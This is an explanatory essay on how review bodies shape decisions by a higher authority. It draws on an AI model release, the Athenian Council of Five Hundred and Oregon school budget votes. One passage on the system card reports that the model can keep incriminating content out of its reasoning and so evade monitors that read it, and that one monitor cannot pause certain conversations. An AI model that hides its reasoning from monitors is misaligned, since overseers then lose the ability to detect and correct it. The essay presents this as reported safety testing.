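# Review bodies that frame AI release decisions for a higher authority

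## What it means to prepare a decision for someone else

A review body examines a matter and prepares it for a deciding authority, the person or body whose decision is final, such as an assembly, an agency head, a chief executive or a board. The arrangement is old and very common. The Council of Five Hundred in Athens prepared the business of the citizens' assembly, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group now advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards around a new AI model are good enough for launch. Although the authority formally holds the power to decide, the review body often chooses which matters come up, what evidence goes with them and how the proposal is worded. Its influence on the outcome can range from none to total.

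### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what such a decision looks like to the person who signs off on it. Astra was the most capable model the company had yet broadly deployed. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model at the critical level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and that the safeguards now reduced the risk of severe harm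 enough for release. It launched Astra two days later.

The file behind that judgement was large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public account of the testing, has 56 figures and 22 tables before the material on later models begins. Its safeguards chapter condenses an internal report, parts of which OpenAI withholds because attackers could use them. That report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

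The card opens with a seven-point summary, which OpenAI also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). Five of the points report improvements or added protections, one reports the Critical rating, and one is bad news. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there, so it could evade monitors that read the reasoning, at least when testers push it to. To its credit, OpenAI included this, but any summary must leave some things out. Another point is that monitoring for misaligned behaviour (actions nobody authorised) covers all the model's tool-using work outside the company. A signer who read only the summary would miss a limit given far down in the safeguards chapter: for one class of requests from software developers, which carry nothing to link one request to the next, the monitor can send an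 alert but cannot pause the conversation.

OpenAI had options between releasing all of Astra and releasing nothing. It opened the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and it kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Somebody had to draw up this plan before anyone could approve it. A further delay was also presumably more awkward than it had been in August, because the company had since told the public that Astra would arrive soon.

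### What a release review examines

A release review is the examination of an AI model before it becomes available inside or outside the company that built it. It usually starts with capability tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. OpenAI's staff suspected that its training data included some of those flaws, so they built a new set from flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff. Experts also tested it on a widely used browser. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. The people preparing the decision make choices throughout. For instance, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set provisional pass marks for three new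 biology tests, and it acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

Reviewers then check what the model refuses, what the monitors catch, who gets access, and how well these safeguards withstand red teams, the people and programs that try to break them. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no attack that met the severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones, and the company added countermeasures.

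The last item is the risk that remains. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the established process: compare the remaining risk with criteria set in advance, add safeguards if it is too high, assess again, and release only once the risk is acceptable. They find this step underdeveloped for advanced AI. Companies tend to judge each risk separately and often don't combine them into a verdict on the whole model, or don't explain how they did, so the largest judgement in the file has the least method behind it. The decision can also be a limited release. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to make its Claude Mythos Preview generally available and offered it to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work only.

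No chief executive can repeat all the testing behind a release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos runs to about 245 pages, and the tests require virologists and browser-security specialists. Checking the scores would not be enough either, because Anthropic concedes in the card that its verdicts on capability rest increasingly on subjective judgement and that it discovered some oversights late in the evaluation. A reader who verifies the scores from the data still mostly has to trust the people who made those judgements.

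Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of this dependence. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until someone studies them, and at least one is very bad. The agent studies them and suggests one. If the principal has done her own study, she picks her favourite. If she has not, and their interests are not too far apart, it is rational for her to approve the agent's suggestion, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Such rubber-stamping is more frequent when the principal is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

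The more a principal investigates for herself, the less effort her agent makes. If E is the probability that the principal is informed and b is the agent's benefit from his favourite project, then raising his chance of finding that project from zero to certainty is worth only (1 − E)b to him, because an informed principal chooses the project she prefers whatever he finds. This is a model, not a finding about AI companies, but it suggests that having the authority look into everything itself is a worse remedy than it sounds.

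### The powers of those who prepare

Gatekeeping is the power to decide whether a matter reaches the deciding authority. It is hard to see from outside because it leaves no rejected proposal. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including staff decisions about which incidents to class as minor. An incident classed as minor may never reach the person who signs the release.

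Proposal power is the power to draft what the authority votes on or signs. A drafter who knows roughly what the authority will accept can write the version they like best within that range.

A preparer may also control the order in which the authority considers the options, which matters most when the authority is a group. Suppose three board members must choose between a full launch, a limited launch and a delay. Anna prefers them in that order. Ben wants the limited launch most and the full launch least. Carla wants the delay most and the limited launch least. By two votes to one, the full launch beats the limited launch, the limited launch beats the delay, and the delay beats the full launch. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third option wins, whichever it is. The order doesn't change the choice of a single signer with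 settled preferences, though the option marked "recommended" probably still has an advantage.

A body can have the separate power to supply evidence without drafting anything. This power includes choosing which tests to run and how to present the results. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores are convenient but can leave out uncertainty and seem more precise than they are. They also find little specific guidance on presenting AI risk estimates to the people who must use them.

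Finally, timing affects how much choice the decision-maker has. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the annual report or thesis arrives. Both usually have to accept what they receive because they have no time to do anything else. They would have had a real choice if the same file had arrived a month earlier.

### Rules, defaults and overrides

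The extent of these powers depends on the rules around the decision. Suppose an apartment building needs a new roof, and the manager collects quotes and brings one to the residents' meeting, which has the authority to decide. Under a closed rule, the residents can only accept or reject the quote. Under an open rule, they can also change it, for example by removing the skylights or asking for cheaper tiles. The default outcome is what happens if they reject the proposal or make no decision, which here means the roof keeps leaking. An override is a decision that departs from the review body's recommendation, as when the manager recommends slate and the meeting orders tile.

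Under a closed rule, what the proposer can get approved depends heavily on the default. The worse the leak, the more expensive a quote the manager can get approved. For an AI model, the usual default is that it stays unreleased, but people inside the company may still use it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review and six weeks before the company published the system card. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how companies make such internal decisions than about their public launches.

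### Check, control, ornament

A review body can act as a check on the higher authority's decisions, take control of them, or have no effect. It acts as a check when it stops something the authority would not want if fully informed, and it takes control when it replaces the authority's preferences with its own.

The test is to compare the actual decision with the one the authority would have made if it had known all the evidence and been free to choose any option. Suppose a chief executive, on her own, would launch a new model to everyone. Testers find that the model can talk a beginner through breaking into a hospital's network, and if she knew this, she would restrict it to vetted users.

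- The reviewers tell her and lay out every option, and she restricts it. The review was a check.
- The reviewers would rather nobody had the model, so they offer her a choice between launching to everyone and shelving it. She shelves it. That is not what she would have chosen with a free hand, and it is what they wanted: control.
- The finding sits on page 180 and she launches to everyone. This also departs from her informed choice, but it is exactly what she would have done with no review at all, so the review was an ornament.

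As the last case shows, identifying an ornament also requires asking what the authority would have done without any review. If the model had been harmless, she would have launched it with or without the reviewers. But one review that changed nothing is a poor reason to dismiss the body, because the labels fit a record of many decisions better than a single one.

A more serious difficulty is that the preparation is judged by the authority's own preference, which may be bad. If the chief executive reads and understands the information about the hospitals but launches anyway, the preparation was faultless by that measure, yet the hospitals are no safer. Many of the people who bear the risk of an AI model are outside the company that releases it. A body that serves the chief executive perfectly may do little for them, and they might be better off with one that took control of the decision.

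### Why agreement proves little

Nobody can rerun a decision with a better-informed authority, so it is tempting to count how often the authority follows the advice. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why that count misleads. Let E again be the probability that the authority is informed, and let a be the probability that both sides favour the same option. Whenever the adviser has a proposal, an uninformed authority accepts it, and an informed one accepts it only if the two happen to agree. The rate of agreement is therefore (1 − E) + Ea. The share of decisions that an informed authority would have taken differently is (1 − E)(1 − a). With invented numbers:

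| | Authority informed (E) | Same favourite (a) | Rate of agreement | Decisions an informed authority would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded authority | 10% | 50% | 95% | 45% |
| Attentive authority | 90% | 94.4% | 95% | 0.6% |

In both rows, an outsider sees the authority follow 95% of recommendations, though the adviser is in control in the top row and the authority is in control in the bottom row. A review body with no influence can score even higher, since reviewers who guess what the authority wants and recommend it will reach 100%. A low rate is not much more informative, because an authority that often overrides its advisers may be ignoring them or may have studied the decisions carefully itself.

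An adviser with no right to stop a release can still decide the outcome if the authority knows too little to object. This complicates the distinction Rosenbacke and colleagues draw between recommending and stopping. In their sense of the word, people who can only warn, audit or recommend do not have control. That is correct about formal rights, and the distinction matters whenever the authority is determined to go ahead.

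They propose counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. This is a better measure than the number of stops, which could be high because the supervisors are vigilant or because the work reaching them is poor. It comes closer to the test because it at least separates review that alters something from review that does not. But it does not show whether a fully informed authority would have wanted the change, and it misses every model that developers fixed or dropped beforehand because they knew the reviewers would object.

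## The Council of Five Hundred in Athens

For several hundred decisions of the citizens' assembly in ancient Athens, the wording on surviving stones shows whether the Council or a speaker at the meeting drafted the text. This is better evidence of who was in charge than a count of how often an authority follows its advisers, which leaves that question open.

The Assembly was open to every adult male citizen, perhaps 30,000 men in the fourth century BC. *How Often Did the Ecclesia Meet?* (Hansen, 1977) gives the accepted view that it held forty ordinary meetings a year, and extra ones in a crisis. A crowd of that size can't easily sort its own business, so this was the job of the Council, which the reformer Cleisthenes had set up in 508 BC.

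### From the Council to the Assembly

Lambert (2020) explains in *British Museum Decrees of the Council and Assembly* that the Council had to refer every policy decision to the Assembly, and the Assembly could not make one without a preliminary resolution from the Council. According to Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, a citizen who carried a motion that the Council had not considered and put on the agenda could be prosecuted.

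The Council controlled which matters reached the Assembly, but the Assembly could force it to put a matter on the agenda of the next meeting, as Canevaro (2019) points out in *On what the Council of 500 did and did not do*.

Some preliminary resolutions contained a full draft for the Assembly to adopt. Historians call these "closed", which is confusing because the Assembly could still amend the draft and so voted under an open rule. "Open" resolutions put a matter on the agenda for debate without recommending anything.

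The Council used an open resolution in 333 BC, when merchants from Kition, a city in Cyprus, wanted to found a sanctuary of Aphrodite in Athens and went first to the Council. *The Kitians granted permission to found a sanctuary of Aphrodite*, a translation of the inscription by Attic Inscriptions Online, includes both the Council's resolution and the Assembly's decision. In the Council, Antidotos proposed that the committee presiding at the next Assembly introduce the merchants. He wanted the Council to advise only that the people hear the merchants, and any Athenian who wished to speak, and then decide as they thought best. Some weeks later, Lykourgos, a leading politician, moved in the Assembly that the merchants be allowed to own a plot of land for the sanctuary, just as the Egyptians had founded one of Isis. The Assembly agreed. According to a commentary published by CNR, Italy's national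 research council, the Assembly met at least once between the two votes, so the merchants either waited for their hearing or needed more than one.

### Changing the Council's draft

When the Council did send a draft, any citizen at the meeting could propose an alternative. The Assembly could rework the text, or accept it and add a supplement, which historians call a rider. Some riders made only small additions. When the Council proposed honours for Aratos of Tenedos, his brothers and the people of their island, the Assembly used a rider to add a missing provision for carving the decree on stone.

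The honours for Herakleides of Salamis, a grain trader, went through more steps, which *The Selective Inscribing of Laws and Decrees in Late Classical Athens* (Lambert 2016) reconstructs. The Assembly first instructed the Council to make a proposal. The Council proposed a gold crown and permission for Herakleides to ask the people for further favours. The Assembly then confirmed the crown and sent an embassy to Dionysios, the tyrant of Herakleia, to recover the trader's sails, which Dionysios had apparently confiscated. Under a closed rule, the Assembly would have had to accept the crown without the embassy or leave Herakleides with nothing. In the formal model of proposal power, the drafter has most to gain from such take-it-or-leave-it offers.

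The Greeks called the right that made this possible *isegoria*, the equal right to speak and make proposals. At each meeting a herald asked who wished to address the people, and laws and decrees regularly refer to "any Athenian who wishes". But few men used this right. Hansen (1981), in *Initiative and Decision*, describes a gulf between the Athenian people and the small number of active citizens. Historians disagree about how small that number was, and some think Athens had many minor politicians whose names are now little known.

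### Who drafted the decrees

From the fourth century on, a decree's opening words usually show where it originated. "The Council and People decided" normally introduces a text that the Council drafted, and "The People decided" introduces one that a speaker moved in the Assembly. According to Canevaro's summary, the Assembly ratified the Council's proposal in about half of the fourth-century decrees found on stone. Speakers proposed the other half directly in the Assembly, either because the Council had sent an open resolution or because its own proposal had failed.

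The historian P. J. Rhodes counted 107 decrees of the first kind and 101 of the second for the years 403 to 321 BC. But Osborne (2016), in *The Changing Face of Athenian Government (403/2–168/7)*, found a large shift that this even split does not show. The table combines Osborne's figures with earlier counts that he reproduces.

| Years BC | Drafted by the Council | Drafted in the Assembly | Council's share |
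|---|---|---|---|
| 403–338 | 82 | 54 | 60% |
| 337–323 | 11 | 42 | 21% |
| 322–319 (oligarchy) | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| 307–301 | 28 | 48 | 37% |
| 262–201 | 65 | 14 | 82% |
| 200–101 | 91 | 13 | 88% |

Lambert disagrees somewhat and thinks that, broadly speaking, decrees drafted in the Assembly were the majority over the fourth century as a whole. Both scholars agree that they were a large majority in the century's last democratic generation.

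Osborne attributes the low shares to a few dominant politicians who moved many of the decrees, rather than to ordinary citizens taking over drafting from the Council. Demades moved at least 23. Stratokles, who was close to the Macedonian king Demetrios, moved at least 26 between 307 and 301 BC, and only one of those certainly began as a Council draft. Osborne presumes that Stratokles had supporters in the Council who sent up open or very general resolutions for him to fill in. On one day in 304/3 he moved at least three decrees honouring friends of the king, and a single invitation to discuss the king's letter would have covered them all.

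Stratokles even moved three decrees from the floor in a year when he sat on the Council. Proposing a decree that way seems to have brought its author more prominence. So "drafted in the Assembly" doesn't always mean drafted by someone outside the Council, and an open resolution could be either a real invitation or an arrangement between friends. The table does establish that the Council never had a monopoly on drafting in the fourth century.

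### What the stones leave out

The Athenians kept papyrus copies of all their laws and decrees in a state archive, but these have perished. Osborne has argued that they also carved every decree on stone. Lambert thinks they carved only a selection, and his evidence is strong. Of the laws and decrees on stone from 352 to 322 BC, 87% grant honours. Lambert compared them with the measures that the politician Demosthenes is known to have proposed in the same years, nearly all of which survive only through mentions in speeches and other literature. Of Demosthenes' measures, 26% grant honours and 65% are of kinds that hardly ever appear on stone, such as sending embassies, moving troops, ordering arrests or fixing the date of a meeting. Only one inscribed decree from the period provides for a military expedition, and it survives because someone copied it into a naval inventory.

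The half-and-half figure therefore mainly describes decrees granting honours, and it would look the same whether the Council drafted nearly all the war decrees or hardly any.

The opening formula of a decree drafted in the Assembly also doesn't show whether the decree followed an open resolution or replaced a Council proposal that the citizens rejected. This matters because only the replacement is an override. No decree resulted when the Assembly rejected a proposal without replacing it, or when the Council declined to pass on a request. The inscriptions are good evidence of the Council's proposal power but provide almost no evidence of its gatekeeping.

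### How far the Council led

Hansen sees fourth-century Athens as a system that separated initiative from decision. The Assembly and the courts made the decisions, but they could not convene themselves or set their own agendas. The Council was an unusually large board of magistrates. Like the other boards, it prepared decisions, summoned the people who would make them, and carried them out. It decided only routine matters itself. The ideas came mostly from individual citizens acting on their own responsibility.

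Canevaro sees a larger role for the Council, as a proper deliberative body central to the making of decrees. He cites the historian Josiah Ober's argument that it gathered and combined knowledge scattered among the citizens. He thinks the Assembly could pass many of the Council's drafts without debate because the Council had already done the necessary deliberation.

Hansen and Canevaro disagree about laws, the general standing rules that Athens distinguished from decrees after 403 BC. Hansen holds that bills reached the lawgivers through the Council. Canevaro replies that no surviving law carries the formula that marks a Council draft, and that in the two cases known in full the bills did not go through the Council. If he is right, the Council had gatekeeping power but no proposal power, because it decided whether to put a preliminary vote on the Assembly's agenda, and once that vote had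 passed, anyone could propose any law.

An Assembly that passed a draft without debate may have been satisfied with it or uninformed about it, since in Aghion and Tirole's model both kinds of authority approve what they receive. Historians can tell the two apart in Athens because an active Assembly left other traces. In the fourth century it added riders and commissioned proposals, as it did for Herakleides. In the later period, when the Council's share passed 80%, Lambert finds no riders arising from debate and no commissioned proposals, and he concludes that the Assembly was increasingly a rubber stamp. Osborne dates the change to soon after 283 BC, when the Athenians had failed to recover their port from the Macedonians and knew how little power they had left. On that explanation, the Council became dominant because citizens lost interest, and the councillors need not have manoeuvred for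 it.

### Lot, rotation and prosecution

The Athenians took several precautions against the Council becoming a power of its own. They chose its members by lot, fifty from each of ten tribes, with a fixed quota for every local community. Councillors had to be at least thirty. They served for one year and could serve only twice in their lives, so nobody could make a career of preparing the Assembly's business. A daily allowance helped poorer men take part. The two-term limit seems to have broken down in the third century, around the time the Assembly grew passive, though there is no evidence that one caused the other.

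Each tribe's fifty councillors took a turn as the presiding group for about a tenth of the year, during which they drew up the agenda. Their chairman, whom they picked by lot, held office for a single night and day and could never hold it again. He kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that housed the treasure and the records. When the Assembly met, he chose nine other councillors by lot, one from each tribe that was not presiding, and handed them the agenda. They ran the meeting and judged the votes. By about 378 BC, the people who wrote the agenda no longer chaired the debate on it. Choosing officials by lot at such short notice also left very little time for anyone to find out whom to bribe.

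Selection by lot did not guarantee fairness. Aristotle reports that the Council once chose the plans for public buildings and awarded the contract for the goddess Athena's robe. The Athenians moved these decisions to a jury because they thought the Council had shown favouritism.

The remaining safeguard made drafters accountable. Councillors were scrutinised before taking office and had to account for their conduct afterwards. Any citizen could also prosecute the author of an unlawful proposal, even if the author did not sit on the Council. After the civil war of 403 BC, for example, the democratic leader Thrasybulus proposed citizenship for everyone who had joined the democrats' return from the port, including some known to be slaves, and another politician, Archinus, prosecuted him for illegality. Hansen stresses that the Assembly was an anonymous crowd that answered to no one, whereas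 a proposer put his name to the motion. The threat of prosecution presumably deterred some useful proposals as well as bad ones.

### Aristotle on who sets the agenda

Aristotle thought that the design of the preparing body helped determine what kind of constitution a city had. In passages of the *Politics* that Hansen collects, he ranks the office that brings business before the people among the most powerful, since somebody has to convene the sovereign body. Where the people rule, this office is usually a council. Elsewhere it may be a board of *probouloi*, or preliminary councillors. Aristotle calls the council democratic and the board oligarchic, because such boards are always small and a few men then settle what the many may discuss. He also advises oligarchs to let the people deliberate only on what the board has already considered, so that the people have a share in government but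 cannot disturb the constitution.

Landauer (2023), in *Demos (a)kurios?*, argues that control of the agenda is central to what Aristotle means by being *kurios*, or sovereign, and that voting alone was not enough. Ordinary Spartans voted, but Greek writers did not call Sparta a democracy. When the Spartans voted in 432 BC on whether Athens had broken the peace, Sthenelaidas, one of their chief magistrates, made a speech for war and then put the question to the vote himself. On Landauer's reading, the equal right to make proposals was partly a defence against this kind of control, because an oligarchy finds it harder to dominate an agenda to which any citizen can add.

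Aristotle also thought that a council loses its power in an extreme democracy, where good pay brings the people constantly to meetings and they handle everything themselves. He was teaching in Athens for most of the years when the Council's share of inscribed decrees was 21%.

### The board of 413 and the coup of 411

Athens had itself tried a board of preliminary councillors. After the city lost its expedition to Sicily in 413 BC, the alarmed citizens chose a board of elderly men to prepare measures as the situation required. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, remarks that panic makes a democracy ready to accept discipline. The Council of Five Hundred and the Assembly continued alongside the board, and the democracy fell in 411 BC.

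The conspirators took control of the agenda before they changed any rule. Thucydides writes that the Council and the Assembly still met but discussed only what the conspirators approved. The conspirators supplied the speakers and reviewed their speeches in advance. Anyone who objected was soon killed, and nobody looked for the killers. Citizens could not tell how many of their neighbours were in the plot, so they kept quiet.

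Pythodorus then moved that the Assembly elect twenty men over forty to join the existing board of ten and draft proposals for the public safety. (Thucydides mentions only ten commissioners.) On paper the procedure was fair, since anyone else could also submit a proposal. Aristotle records that one citizen, Cleitophon, added a rider telling the committee to look into the laws of Cleisthenes.

The committee first proposed that the presiding councillors be required to put to the vote any motion offered for the public safety. It then abolished prosecutions for illegal proposals and made it punishable by death to try to bring one. According to Thucydides, the decisive meeting took place in a temple precinct at Colonus, more than a mile outside the city, where the commissioners moved only that any Athenian could propose whatever he liked without penalty. The conspirators then proposed to end pay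 for office and hand the government to a council of four hundred. They dissolved the Council of Five Hundred a month before the next one was due to take office.

This only partly fits Aristotle's warning. A small board did help draft the measures that ended the democracy, but it had existed for two years without doing so. The murders also contributed much to the democracy's fall, as did the hope that the king of Persia would more readily ally himself with an oligarchy. The Council did not stop any of this. Selection by lot and rotation made it hard to bribe or pack, but did not protect its members from being killed.

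The commissioners removed all limits on the right to make proposals, the reverse of what Aristotle's account would lead one to expect. As a result, the Council could no longer hold a motion back, and the courts could no longer punish the person who proposed it. Because only one side dared to speak in the Assembly, the change helped only that side.

The new regime of the Four Hundred was supposed to answer to a wider body of five thousand citizens, but that body existed only in name. The Athenians deposed the Four Hundred after about four months, following a naval defeat. Aristotle names two of the regime's own leaders, Aristocrates and Theramenes, as chiefly responsible. They objected that the Four Hundred kept every decision to themselves and referred nothing to the Five Thousand.

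## School budget votes and a flying club: measuring the power to propose

Athenians who disliked the Council's draft could rewrite it at the meeting, and under an open resolution they wrote the proposal themselves. Voters in Oregon's school districts in the 1970s could only vote yes or no on a single budget that the district put on the ballot. If they voted no, the district could spend only what state law let it raise without their consent, which in many places was too little to run the schools.

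This is a closed rule with a harsh default outcome. The default varied widely between districts for reasons dating back to 1916, so economists could estimate how much money the power to propose was worth.

### A budget to take or leave

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) supplied the model behind those estimates. One person, the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it by majority vote. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the town needs more schooling than it wants to pay for. The law fixes the budget that takes effect if the proposal fails, so the setter can't change it.

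The arithmetic is easiest with one voter. Call her ideal budget v and the default q, and suppose that q is lower than v. Suppose also that her preferences are symmetric, meaning that she minds a budget $10 too high exactly as much as one $10 too low. If she votes no, she ends up v − q below her ideal. She will therefore put up with anything as much as v − q above it. The highest budget she accepts is

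v + (v − q) = 2v − q

and the setter proposes exactly that. (She is then indifferent, and the model has her vote yes. A real setter would ask for slightly less.) If her ideal is 100, the results are:

| Default (q) | Budget she approves | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 (the setter proposes nothing) | 20 |

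Lowering the default by one unit raises the budget by one unit. In the first three rows, the voter ends up as far from her ideal as if she had voted no, so the right to vote has gained her nothing. Under an open rule, she would amend the proposal to 100, whatever the default. In the last row, the default is already more than she wants, so no higher budget can pass and the setter keeps the default.

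A setter with more modest aims proposes less than the maximum that would pass. If the superintendent thinks 130 is the right budget and the default is 40, the result is 130, although 160 would have passed.

With many voters, the setter looks for the largest budget that half of them will accept. Economists usually expect majority voting to produce the budget preferred by the median voter, who has as many neighbours wanting to spend more as wanting to spend less. That outcome depends on rival proposals. When only one person can propose, the median voter can't hold out for a better offer.

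Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this oddity with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. On an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. But in their model, the more decrepit the old bridge, the more the department can spend on its replacement. In their example with three voters, if the old bridge is bad enough, all three would prefer a cheaper replacement than the one they approve.

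Voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking them. In the table, the budget is 200 if the district needs the voter's approval for every dollar. If the district can raise 80 without her, the budget is 120, which is much closer to what she wants.

Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a reform that was popular at the time. Congress was considering bills under which it would review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years to get rid of wasteful ones. But if most members want to keep a programme, the agency can use a default of zero as a threat, particularly if the committees are too overloaded to review its request properly. They concluded that a default above zero would control spending better, as long as the agencies kept the power to propose.

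### What happened in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model because, for historical reasons, the default varied widely between school districts. Each district could levy a certain sum without a vote, and that sum grew by 6% a year from a base that depended on what the district had spent in 1916. A district that had spent generously that year could have a comfortable default half a century later, while many others had a default of zero. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to go to the voters every year. In several cases voters had refused and the schools had shut.

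Districts with a poor default should spend more if the setter had the power that Romer and Rosenthal described, but the default should make no difference if competition between proposals produced the median voter's budget.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated how proposed spending per student varied with the default, after allowing for family income, the number of students per family and what an extra dollar of spending would cost a typical household. They assumed that below some threshold a district couldn't open its schools at all, so a default of $50 would frighten voters as much as a default of zero. From the data, they estimated this threshold at about $211 per student, compared with an average proposal of $957.

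Districts just below the threshold proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it, though the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 4% to 25%. The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but it is much weaker than in the simple formula, where cutting the default from 80 to 40 raises the budget by a third.

Above the threshold, the pattern reversed, and a default 10% higher went with a proposal nearly 2% higher. On these estimates, a district with a default of about $430 would have proposed as much as one whose schools would close. The simple model rules this out for any default below what voters want. A later version by Romer and Rosenthal, in which the setter can't predict who will turn out to vote, allows the slope to go either way, so this part of the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the theory. The 1971 data show a jump in proposed budgets at the point where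 a "no" meant closed schools, but they don't support the broader claim that the worse the default, the bigger the budget.

Votes depended on what voters believed the default was, and they were badly informed. Districts received state aid averaging $229 per student, which formed part of the default. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Districts could spend it on top of the budget that voters thought they were approving, which raised proposals by roughly 30%. Voters' ignorance of the aid also made the threat of closure more convincing, since counting it would have put nearly every district above the threshold. By these figures, districts gained about twice as much from this ignorance as from the threat itself.

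The votes fit the model fairly well. A setter who asks for as much as possible should win narrowly, and the average "yes" vote was between 50% and 54% in each round. Voters did limit how much a setter could ask for. Ladha and colleagues calculated that in an average district, asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected "yes" vote from 53.5% to 44.6%.

The law allowed a district to try again after a defeat, however, and most did. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. The researchers expected superintendents to learn from a defeat and ask for less, but found no clear sign that they did. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget to the voters again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%.

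Turnout may explain why this worked. Ladha and colleagues mention a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children came to vote. They also suggest that some people who first voted no changed their minds as closure approached. A right to reject gives voters less power if the proposer can keep resubmitting proposals as a deadline nears.

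Comparing districts at one moment can mislead, because those with a low default may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. A better test came in May 1987, when Oregon voters changed the rule by approving a "safety net" by 55.5% to 44.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. A district whose request failed could then keep levying as much as voters had last approved. The default, which had often been zero or very low, became at least the previous year's spending in dollars.

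In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the default. This is the strongest evidence from Oregon because outcomes changed once rejection became tolerable, while the state and the kinds of officials and elections stayed the same. Romer and Rosenthal had also written the original model and run the earlier test, so the finding is not an independent confirmation.

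The model also implies a drawback to the safety net. Suppose a setter had used the threat of closure to push a budget to 160 when voters wanted 100. The next year, 160 would be the default, and the setter could keep it by proposing nothing. Inflation would slowly reduce its real value, but voters could no longer cut it by voting no.

The model fits some places better than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget votes in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like setters who want the biggest budget possible, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Officials in small districts may hear more often from the people who pay, or may simply want what their neighbours want.

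Rosenthal (1990) conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. To predict anything, a researcher has to specify what the setter and the voters want, which rules bind them, how far ahead they look and what each of them knows.

### The same model for an AI release

With those reservations, the model can be applied to a decision about an AI model. The illustration below uses invented numbers and doesn't describe any company.

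For example, release options could run on a scale from 0 (release without safeguards) to 100 (no release). The deciding authority is a chief executive whose ideal is 60, perhaps a launch to vetted customers with close monitoring. She prefers options closer to 60, whether above or below it, and can only accept or reject what the review body drafts. The review body might favor launching and want 0, or be cautious and want 100.

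If the default is no release, rejecting the proposal leaves her 40 away from her ideal, so she will accept anything from 20 to 100. The launch-minded drafter proposes 20, and she accepts it. The cautious drafter sends her no proposal, so the model stays unreleased.

If the default is to release the model as it is, rejecting a proposal leaves her 60 from her ideal. The launch-minded drafter then sends her no proposal and gets 0. The cautious drafter proposes no release at all, which she accepts because it is only 40 from her ideal.

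The table adds a default close to what she wants, such as a limited release at 70.

| Default outcome | Launch-minded drafter obtains | Cautious drafter obtains | Result under an open rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release (100) | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Release as is (0) | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Limited release (70) | 50 | 70 | 60 |

A rule of "no release unless someone approves it" prevents a launch-minded drafter from getting a release by keeping quiet. But it also gives that drafter leverage, because the chief executive dislikes having no product and so approves a launch with far fewer safeguards than she wanted. A default near her own ideal gives either drafter much less leverage, as the safety net did in Oregon.

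The first row fits most public launches. The second is closer to internal use, where staff may already have the model and a drafter who is content with that has no reason to ask anyone for a decision.

This argument depends heavily on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is the closed rule. A chief executive can normally send a proposal back and ask for another, which Oregon's voters could do only by defeating a budget and waiting. She loses that power in practice if the launch is two days away, or if she doesn't know that a version with more safeguards is feasible. Two other assumptions are that the drafter has a fair idea of what she will accept and that there is only a single decision. Real drafters expect to work with the same chief executive again and can lose their jobs.

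The model also treats safeguards as one quantity, although a plan could be strict about who gets access and lax about monitoring. It takes her ideal of 60 as given, but the people who draft the proposal may also supply the evidence on which she forms her view, in which case they can change her ideal as well as exploit it.

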